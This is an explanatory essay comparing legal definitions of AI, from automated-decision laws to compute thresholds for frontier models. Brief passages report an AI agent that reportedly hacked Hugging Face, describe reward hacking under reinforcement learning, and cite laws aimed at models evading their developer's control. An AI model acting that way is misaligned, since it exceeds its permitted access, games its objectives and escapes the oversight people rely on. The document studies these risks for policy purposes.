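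Size is the least principled of the four. Australia's privacy law applies to federal agencies, to organisations with a turnover above A$3 million and to some others. The 2022 bill in Congress would have applied mainly to companies with yearly revenue above $50 million or data on more than a million people. A small landlord's spreadsheet can harm a rejected tenant as much as a large landlord's can, so the only justification for such thresholds is the cost of compliance. Colorado's new law has no size threshold and binds any "person doing business in Colorado". Its list of decisions includes public benefits, but it is unclear whether a public benefits office counts as a person doing business.

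Finally, drafters exclude particular tools and activities by name. California and Colorado both list spreadsheets, but on different conditions. California excludes them only if they do not replace human decision-making, so its test is still about the decision. Colorado's exemption depends on whether a person has to analyse the spreadsheet, but also on whether it uses machine learning, which is the kind of technical test that decision-based laws were supposed to avoid. A manager who studies a spreadsheet before choosing whom to promote is outside Colorado's law if people wrote the formulas, but may be inside it if machine learning produced them.

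An exclusion can also remove the cases that people most want the law to cover. Colorado's definition of "consequential decision" excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention, including monitoring and reporting controls required by law. An office that stops payments because a claimant seems to have under-reported income might argue that it is preventing fraud. The claimant could reply that the exclusion is for security controls, and this was an eligibility decision, which the law expressly covers. The claimant has the better argument, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

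### Five laws compared

The table lists the laws roughly by how much the computer must contribute to a decision before they apply, from most to least. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Richardson quotes Article 22 of the GDPR and the Canadian directive as it stood in 2022, and Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the Californian definition.

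| Law | The computer's role | Decisions covered | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" | Those with legal or "similarly" significant effects | 25 May 2018 |
| California, 2025 rules | Technology that "uses computation to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | Finance, housing, education, work and health care | 1 January 2026; duties for this technology from 1 January 2027 |
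| Australia, Privacy Principle 1.7 | A "computer program" that makes a decision or does something "substantially and directly related to making" one | Those that could "significantly affect the rights or interests" of a person | 10 December 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision", if the technology is also "used to materially influence" the decision | "Consequential" decisions in seven areas | 1 January 2027 |
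| Canada, federal directive | "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers" | Administrative decisions by federal departments | 1 April 2019, with compliance required a year later |

DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025) gives the Californian dates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay Colorado's law.

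Small differences in wording change which programs a law covers. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) advises companies that comply with the GDPR that they may still have something to disclose in Australia, which also covers programs that only help a person to decide. In Colorado, an output has "materially influenced" a decision if it was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Australia's test is stricter, since the program's contribution must be a key factor in the person's decision.

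Laws with wider wording do not necessarily impose heavier duties. Australia requires an organisation to state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or help to make. It gives people no right to an individual notice, an explanation or an appeal. Article 22 covers far fewer decisions but forbids them, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. This resembles Richardson's advice to use a broad definition to find out what systems exist and a narrower one to impose duties.

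California narrowed the wording of its rules as it drafted them. A draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), the state's privacy regulator, covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decisions (CPPA, 2024). One commenter objected that "automated decisionmaking" was a European term for decisions made solely by machines. The final rules dropped the wording about facilitating decisions, and the CPPA also removed its references to artificial intelligence. Another commenter feared that companies would then claim their systems were exempt because they were AI, but the agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition. That reply is convincing, because no court would deny that a language model is technology that uses computation.

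### One hiring score and two reviewers

Under California's final rules, a business "substantially replaces" human decision-making if it uses a technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker sets out three conditions for human involvement, all of which the reviewer must meet:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
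- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job. Its software scores each from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting anyone below 70. One applicant scores 64, largely because of an eighteen-month gap in her employment.

In the first version of the story, the reviewer knows that the software deducts points for gaps and that the score doesn't measure skill. He reads the application, finds that the gap was parental leave, and compares her experience with what the job requires. He can invite her to an interview without anyone's permission, and he sometimes overrules the score. He meets all three conditions, so the software has not substantially replaced a human decision. The rules on automated decisions therefore do not apply, even if he rejects her for another reason.

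In the second version, the reviewer has the same training and formal authority. She opens the list of people below 70, selects all of them and clicks "reject". She meets the first condition and perhaps the last, but she fails the second because she has not analysed anything. The company has therefore used the score to make a decision without human involvement. The rules require it, among other things, to notify applicants before it uses the software and, subject to exceptions, to give them a way to opt out.

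The software, the score and quite possibly the letter to the applicant are the same in both versions. The legal result depends on what the reviewer did, which the applicant can't observe and the company may not have recorded. A reviewer can also meet the conditions for some applicants but not others. If the software ranks all 400 and the reviewer carefully studies only the top 40, nobody has reviewed the other 360, and the natural reading is that the software rejected them.

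Colorado's law would probably apply in both versions, because the score was a real factor in the decision. A rejected applicant would be entitled to a description of the software's role within thirty days. She could also ask for "meaningful human review" by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The company must provide this only so far as it is "commercially reasonable". In California, having a competent human reviewer takes the software outside the rules. Colorado's law would still apply, so a company has less reason to invent a reviewer there.

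### Whether "decision" becomes the new loophole

Critics argue that decision-based laws only change what companies dispute, from whether their software is AI to whether it made a decision or "substantially" replaced anyone. JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* notes that California defines "substantially replace" but not "replace". The Law Council of Australia's *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* finds that the Australian terms also leave considerable room for interpretation.

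The simplest way to evade such a law is to have a person approve every automated decision. This has been possible under Article 22 of the GDPR since 2018, because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, though courts have had some success in preventing it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform after software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic, and that Uber had not shown that they were qualified to judge the cases or had properly considered the drivers' circumstances.

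Companies can also divide the work, so that one calculates and another decides. In one case, a bank refused a woman a loan on the basis of her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there could otherwise be a gap in the woman's protection, because the bank would not have the information needed to explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to provide it.

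SCHUFA is probably the best evidence for the decision-based view. The court described the scoring as using mathematical and statistical methods, and did not need to consider whether such methods count as AI. The European Commission and its critics still disagree about whether logistic regression does. But the ruling has limits, because national courts must decide what "draws strongly" means in each case, and a lender that gives a score moderate weight may still fall outside it.

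Later rulings have given the right more substance. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough.

Regulators have also imposed fines, several of them for poor explanations. Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for refusing to give a customer specific reasons why its software had rejected their credit card application. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 in a similar case. Italy's regulator fined the delivery company Foodinho €5 million in 2024 for a wider set of breaches, including some involving automated decisions about its riders. These fines are small compared with the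 GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and they give a large company only a modest reason to make sure its human reviewers really review decisions.

The hardest disputes are about whether anyone has made a decision. OAIC's paper gives the example of an engineering firm that advertises on a job site whose software shows the advertisement mainly to men. A woman who would have applied never sees it. Australian law counts a failure to decide as a decision, which helps her, but OAIC still thought the case uncertain enough to ask the public about it in May. It followed up with guidance on 30 September, announced in OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). She would probably have no claim under Colorado's new law, because it doesn't count advertising as a consequential decision.

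Automation bias is a more basic problem than any of these evasions. A trained reviewer with full authority can read every file and still agree with the score almost every time because it was the first thing on the screen. This would count as human involvement under California's conditions. A 99% agreement rate might mean that the reviewer defers to the software or that the software is accurate, and an inspector could tell which only by checking how the reviewer handles cases the software gets wrong.

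Wider wording reduces the incentive to evade the law. If the law covers output that merely assists a decision, a company gains nothing by adding a reviewer. But the law then also covers many harmless tools, and drafters respond with long lists of exclusions like Colorado's. Such broad coverage seems worthwhile where the duty is light, as in Australia, but is harder to justify where every covered tool needs an audit.

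Even a light duty depends on organisations admitting that it applies to them. The OAIC reviewed 23 Australian government agencies with statutory authority to use automated decision-making and found that 17% disclosed using it in the information they must publish. Another 9% were probably using it without saying so there, and the OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 74% used it. Some of those agencies may never use their authority. Still, people can hardly contest automated decisions they don't know about, and most of the rulings under Article 22 began when someone suspected that a decision was automated and complained.

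### Harms that involve no decision about a person

A decision-based law covers harm caused by a refusal, a score or a price, but much of what worries people about AI happens in other ways. If someone uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a classmate, Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions would not apply, because making the picture is not a decision about something like a job or a loan. The EU can ban systems that make such pictures because its Act applies to AI systems in general. The state rules also would not cover a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice or a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian.

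The laws in Australia, California and Colorado also miss some harmful decisions about places or groups, because they all require the technology to process personal data. Richardson mentions a formula that New York City used to recommend which fire stations to close. It was supposed to leave response times unchanged, but the fires that followed killed and displaced thousands of people. Her definitions would cover the formula, since a city used computation in a policy that affected safety. The three laws might not, because a program that compares fire stations might process no personal data.

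Misuse by third parties fits this approach worst. Requirements to update a privacy policy or offer human review are of no use against a criminal who clones a woman's voice to trick her father into sending money. The company that built the voice model could act against the fraud, but in Colorado a developer's duties depend on whether it supplied the technology for use in consequential decisions. The law also excludes general chatbots from its definition if nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. These limits are reasonable for a law about loans and jobs, but they mean that the developer of a model capable of writing malicious software could have no duties under the law, however dangerous the model was.

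## The view that law should target harms and leave AI undefined

People who would leave AI undefined think that lawmakers should start from the harm, and that existing laws cover many of the harms attributed to AI, whether or not AI was used. For example, a criminal who clones a woman's voice to trick her father into sending money has committed fraud, and a prosecutor can prove it without showing that AI produced the voice. Laws on automated decisions don't cover this crime, but fraud laws covered it before voice cloning existed.

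Supporters of this view differ over how specifically such a law should refer to technology. Schuett would drop the word "AI" but still name whatever makes a particular kind of system risky. Others want laws that mention no technology, such as a ban on hiring discrimination that applies to both a prejudiced manager and an employer using biased software.

### Replacing "AI" with the causes of a risk

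Schuett found no definition of AI that met the most important of his six requirements, so he proposes that lawmakers choose the risk they want to reduce, identify its main cause, and define that cause instead. The cause may be a technique (how developers make the system), an application (what people use it for) or a capability (what it can do).

Schuett gives examples of techniques, applications and capabilities that a law could name. One technique is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. If the reward covers only the main goal, the program may do damage that the reward ignores, or find a way to collect the reward without doing the job. A law against those faults could name reinforcement learning. A law could also name an application such as facial recognition, where the risks include racial bias and loss of privacy. For capabilities,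 Schuett compares a virtual assistant that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays with one that can buy things. Only the second might call for consumer protection rules.

He graded all three kinds of cause against the requirements he had applied to definitions of AI.

| Does it meet the requirement? | Existing definitions of AI | Technique | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
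| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

All three do better than "AI", mainly because it is easier to establish whether a program recognises faces than whether it is intelligent. But each is under-inclusive, since a risk rarely comes from one technique, application or capability alone. Schuett thinks techniques are easy to identify, which may be too generous. The EU's dispute over logistic regression suggests that this depends on how they are defined. His own definition of supervised learning, as learning a function from labelled examples, would have settled that dispute, because that is how the benefits office obtained its regression.

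Schuett prefers to combine causes, and his example is a law for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". He takes his definition of facial recognition from a group of EU data protection authorities: the automatic processing of images of people's faces to identify, verify or categorise them. That definition alone would cover a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner. The law enforcement condition excludes the phone and an airline that checks faces at the boarding gate. The supervised learning condition excludes a police program that compares measurements its programmers chose, such as the distance between the eyes.

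Each addition spares some systems that don't need the rule, which is why Schuett likes the method, but it can also exclude systems that do. If police wrongly arrest a man because a program matched his face, he suffers the same harm whether the program learned to compare faces or followed rules that people wrote. A police force could also escape the law by buying a system that learned without labelled examples. Schuett names supervised learning because it can reproduce bias in the training data, but he says the same of unsupervised learning, which uses no labels. The law would probably be better without the words about supervised learning. It would then cover face matching by police, whichever technique they used, and would look much like a decision-based statute.

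Schuett thought the EU was already close to his approach. He called the term "AI" in the 2021 draft of the AI Act an "empty shell", because a list of techniques and a list of high-risk uses determined what the law covered. The final Act dropped the list of techniques, so the definition itself had to separate AI from ordinary software.

The approach is harder to apply to future systems that might match people at most cognitive tasks, because nobody can be sure which techniques will produce them and people could use them for almost anything. Schuett would turn to capabilities that might lead to such systems, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". A spam filter that keeps learning from its users' corrections arguably fits that definition.

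### Laws that name no technology

Casey and Lemley (2019), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that a correct definition of robots or AI exists, because the technologies are too varied and change too fast. Their main advice to lawmakers is to "regulate verbs, not nouns". Lawmakers who want safer roads, for example, should forbid dangerous driving, and they need not decide whether a car with some autonomous features is a robot.

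Another example, discussed in Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019), is the American Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016. Congress passed it because touts were using bots to buy up concert tickets, but the offence is getting round the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. A tout who got round them by hand would break the same rule as one who used a bot.

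Laws that rely on nouns can cover too much or too little. In Casey and Lemley's view, California defined "bot" so broadly in a law on social media that a person with a smartphone might count as one. American vehicle safety standards presumed that only humans can drive, which could keep the safest drivers off the road. The safety standards also show that leaving AI out of a law does not necessarily make it neutral, since their drafters never mentioned AI but still built in an assumption about technology.

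Casey and Lemley accept that some laws have to distinguish robots from people. For those laws, they want courts to decide case by case, using six functional criteria, and regulators to write a temporary definition if one is unavoidable. Schuett replies that this only moves the problem, because the courts' rulings would have to meet the same requirements as a statute. He suspects the disagreement partly reflects legal tradition, since common law lawyers are more used to judges developing definitions. Companies in any tradition would still have to guess at their duties until someone sued. Leaving definitions to regulators has also become harder in the United States. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, though Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term.

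Nicholas Garcia, an editor of Cavello and colleagues' Aspen Digital handbook, makes a more cautious case in its closing chapter, "When Not to Define AI". He argues that AI makes some risks more salient, more scalable or more opaque, but "rarely invents those risks from whole cloth". Discrimination, unsafe products and invasions of privacy all predate modern AI. He also notes that laws defining AI tend to rely on companion terms such as "high-risk system" and "consequential decision" to settle who has which duties, and he suggests that those terms are sometimes enough without a definition of AI.

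Garcia also worries about laws tied to the technology of their day. Early American telecommunications law assumed voice calls over dedicated circuits, so later data networks, which broke messages into packets, were hard to classify. He calls definitions unavoidable in many contexts, but wants drafters to ask first whether their aims depend on defining AI.

Garcia's claim that AI rarely creates new risks is plausible, but it doesn't show that laws against old harms will work when AI causes them. Many of these laws depend on victims to notice the harm, work out who caused it and complain. If AI makes harms larger in scale and harder to trace, as Garcia grants, a law can forbid the right conduct and still work badly.

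### A hiring score under discrimination law

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job through the hiring software that deducts points for gaps in employment. Applicants need a score of 70 to pass, and 100 of the men and 60 of the women reach it, so 50% of the men pass but only 30% of the women do. The applicant who scored 64 because of her parental leave wants to sue.

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a woman can claim indirect discrimination if software scoring her job application deducts points for gaps in her work history. She must show that the employer applied the same rule to everyone, that the rule put women at a particular disadvantage, and that it put her at that disadvantage. The employer must then justify the rule as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, perhaps by showing that people with gaps do worse in the job and that no fairer test would work as well.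 Nobody has to establish whether the software is AI, because her claim would be the same if a manager had deducted the points by hand.

The British government relies on this feature of the law. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that liability under existing legislation is the same for AI, linear regression and other statistical methods (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

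Discrimination law can also deal with some opaque procedures. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a promotion test that older and ethnic minority civil servants failed more often than their colleagues, for reasons nobody could identify. The court held that the claimants did not have to explain why. This would help a job applicant assessed by a neural network that even its developers can't interpret. However, the civil servants had figures on who had passed, which a rejected job applicant usually lacks.

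A law that targets harms covers only the harms its drafters thought of. The Act, for example, protects only certain characteristics, such as sex, race, age and disability. If the software deducted points for every house move, an applicant who had moved often would have no claim unless the deduction disadvantaged a protected group more than others.

### What bank supervisors mean by a "model"

American bank supervisors have long overseen statistical models without calling them AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of these supervisors, the OCC, withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The main guidance, from 2011, covered any "model", meaning a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. That definition includes both a logistic regression and a neural network that predicts which borrowers will default.

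In April 2026 the agencies replaced the 2011 text with a narrower one, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (roughly, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

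If banks ran the three benefits offices' programs, the guidance would cover neither the clerk's formula nor the language model. It would probably cover the regression, because the footnote applies the principles to traditional statistical models, though a bank could argue that a model with three weights is not complex. The EU's definition of AI does nearly the opposite, since it includes language models and leaves the regression in dispute.

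The guidance describes good practice for the models it covers. A bank tests a model before relying on it, compares its predictions with what later happened, and watches for declining performance as customers or markets change. Throughout, experts critically review the model, and they are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. How much of this a bank does depends on how much business the model affects and what the model is for. The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even if the seller won't reveal the code.

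These are sensible ways to manage a scoring program, whatever its technique, and the 2011 version was a good example of general rules, but the new version is a weaker one. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and estimate each borrower's chance of default. The guidance is about estimates of this kind, but the bank must now decide whether the program is generative AI. Supervisors had avoided that sort of question by using the word "model". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general risk-management duties still apply to generative AI, and that the agencies were planning to request information about how banks use it.

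The guidance is also limited. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, but a bank may lose little by unfairly refusing a few hundred good borrowers. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

### What the UK committee found

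Britain is a good test of the case for general law because its government has chosen to regulate AI mainly through existing legislation. In September 2026, after an inquiry of more than a year, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called the resulting law "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI bill. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 59 numbered findings in the report, 20 of them recommendations.

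Much of the committee's criticism concerns the people harmed. A worker flagged by software for disciplinary action, or a driver it picks out for a police stop, may never learn that a program was involved. People who do find out may be unable to discover why it flagged them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the inquiry that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", Computer Weekly reported.

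The committee also thinks the law puts responsibility on the wrong people. Existing duties fall mainly on whoever uses a system, and the committee found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers. A small employer that buys hiring software may be liable for its bias but have no way to find or correct it.

The remedies also mostly come after the harm. Narayan told the committee that in most fields regulators check whether a system complies with the law once it is in use. At a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing three weeks earlier, Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which no developed country would leave without a specific regulator. She asked the regulators for equality, data protection and communications whether any could refuse to approve a new AI product. The equality and data protection regulators said they could not.

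The committee's proposed bill would place heavier duties on riskier systems, require prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights, and make organisations disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. A single regulator would enforce it. The bill would also ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques. When it announced the report, the committee called for a public consultation on exactly what to prohibit. In November another committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), included liability and redress among ten gaps in British AI policy.

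The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners published the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) to complain about the delay. Narayan's evidence from February is therefore still the fullest defence of the government's approach, although it came before the findings. He compared AI to the internet rather than to medicines, and said that people harmed by it could already sue or complain to a regulator. But he conceded that he had not seen a single review of the gaps in the law on AI, and he worried that regulators might not keep up with offenders who automate.

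### How far general law can answer

Some of these problems can be solved without defining AI. People could have a right to know why they were refused something, whatever produced the refusal. American law has given rejected loan applicants a right to specific reasons since the 1970s. Such a rule may protect more people than the disclosure duty the committee wants. The committee describes AI systems as machine systems that, broadly speaking, "perceive, learn and act". A benefits office with a fixed €500 rule could avoid disclosure by saying that its program does not learn, but it would find it harder to avoid a duty to explain why it stopped a payment.

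Lawmakers could deal with the difficulty of proof in a similar way. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposes a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination. The Equality Act already shifts the burden to the employer once a claimant proves facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination. Parliament could require less initial proof from the claimant for any selection procedure that an employer can't explain, including a manager's hunch. An applicant would still have to suspect discrimination before she sued, so this reform would do little without a right to reasons.

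Regulators told the committee they were short of money as well as time. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, and its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly first. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly. A new statute would do little if they could not afford to enforce it, though more money would not give a regulator the power to block a product.

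Stephenson's own example of a poorly regulated area shows why a focus on AI can mislead. Britain's tax authority tried to find people who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of the cases it identified, the claimants had not left permanently. Some had come home over the Irish land border, where the travel data missed them. The most obvious remedy, checking with families before acting on incomplete records, would be the same if a clerk had compared two lists.

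General laws can still miss new products because drafters have to describe what the laws cover, and even ministers who prefer general law sometimes have to name the technology. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users interact, search services and pornography sites. The communications regulator, Ofcom, regards its rules as technology-neutral, but some chatbots fell outside the Act because they did not connect users with one another or search the web. The government asked Parliament for powers to close the gap. It had also decided that developers needed a distinct criminal liability for AI that can create child sexual abuse material.

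The objection about timing is harder to answer, because a legislature that wants to inspect or license products before release has to say which products. It doesn't have to define the tools people discriminate with in order to ban discrimination. Some general laws do work in advance without asking whether a program is AI. Data protection law, for example, requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data beforehand, and in some cases to consult the regulator. Prevention will never be complete either, and Pi and Proctor argue in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* that AI regulation has concentrated on it too heavily and needs better ways for people to challenge harm that has already happened.

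This matters more when a remedy after the event would do little good. A tribunal can compensate the woman who lost a job interview, and a benefits office can repay what it wrongly withheld, but neither can undo an eviction. Compensation would mean much less after a disaster that killed thousands of people. The human rights committee's proposed prohibitions therefore include developing AI powerful enough to cause widespread, very serious harm, including by evading human control. A regulator could not enforce that ban without a way to tell which systems it covers.

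## The view that only the most capable models need their own definition

Some people think the law needs to define only AI systems as dangerous as those in the British committee's proposed ban. They would leave the harms that AI shares with ordinary software to ordinary law. They argue that a few very capable models might guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, or break into a hospital's computers without supervision, which no spreadsheet can do.

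*California SB 53* (2025) comes close to this position. It concerns "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage. The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from other sources, such as a chemistry textbook.

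Such a narrow law has practical advantages. Miranda Bogen, who covers SB 53 in Cavello and colleagues' handbook, quotes the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, as aiming at "a small number of well-resourced companies". These companies can afford to meet demanding duties, and nobody else needs legal advice on whether a regression "infers". SB 53 repeats the OECD's wording about inference, but that wording has little effect on which models the law covers, because regressions use far less computation than the law requires.

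Rules that apply before release also make more sense for these models. Other companies may build thousands of products on a single model, so one fix by its developer can protect everyone who uses those products.

The argument depends on the most capable models adding real danger beyond what people can already do with search engines and ordinary hacking tools. There is some evidence that they do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But anyone who accepts the argument still has to write a test that identifies the dangerous models.

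### How a compute threshold works

Most drafters have chosen compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Early research found that models with more training compute tended to be more capable, and nobody had a better way to predict which models would develop dangerous abilities. For a large language model, the standard estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

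The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. To predict one token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of six. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, so counting all of them overestimates the computation.

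Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

This is 63% of the EU's main threshold, 10²⁵. If the developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text, the result is 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. The smaller model would also exceed it if the developer used about 24 trillion tokens.

A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. If 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second run at 40% of that speed, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A company has to plan and pay for a month's use of 10,000 expensive chips, so it can hardly exceed the threshold by accident.

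### The rules in Europe, California and New York

The EU has two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower one. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text description. This is only an indication, and a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. Models with only about a billion parameters can reach the lower threshold, so it covers many models well below the frontier. Their developers mainly have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the AI Act exempts many open-source developers from the documentation requirement.

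The higher level is closer to the view that only the most capable models need a definition. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training begins.

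A developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not exempt the developer, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

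California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, so the model with 400 billion parameters is above the European threshold but below both American ones. California's SB 53 requires every developer above the threshold to publish basic facts about a new model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summaries of their assessments.

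New York took longer to reach nearly the same definitions. The original version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute. The New York State Senate's text also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. According to JD Supra, the smaller model was covered if its compute cost more than $5 million, and a "large developer" was one that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

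Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she had negotiated became law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It adopted California's definitions and dropped the clause on distillation. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

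In December 2026 the tests compare as follows.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Above 10²³ suggests a general-purpose model; above 10²⁵ creates a presumption of systemic risk | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Capability | Must match the most advanced models; the Commission can designate models below the line | General output and a wide range of tasks, but no test for dangerous abilities | Same as California |
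| Revenue | No test | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | Above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Who can change the line | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The legislature, with advice from a state office |
| Start date | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ line by a "delegated act", which needs no new legislation, though the European Parliament and the member states can block it. It can change the 10²³ line more easily, by revising its guidelines. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave that figure as 10²³ at the end of July. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold but not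 work on the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission does not appear to have changed the 10²⁵ line since.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Under SB 53, it must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. New York's office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and will recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028. But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) does not expressly allow the office to change the 10²⁶ threshold on its own.

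### Where compute and danger come apart

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. One reason is that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that amount halves every year, a model that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched two years later with only 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore become too narrow. It can become too broad at the same time, because cheaper chips let more companies cross it with models that are far behind the leaders.

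EU law deals with the second problem by comparing each model with the most advanced ones of its day, so a developer whose model has fallen behind can ask to be released from the duties. But a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, even if more capable models exist by then. California's legislators acknowledged this in the opening findings of SB 53, writing that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

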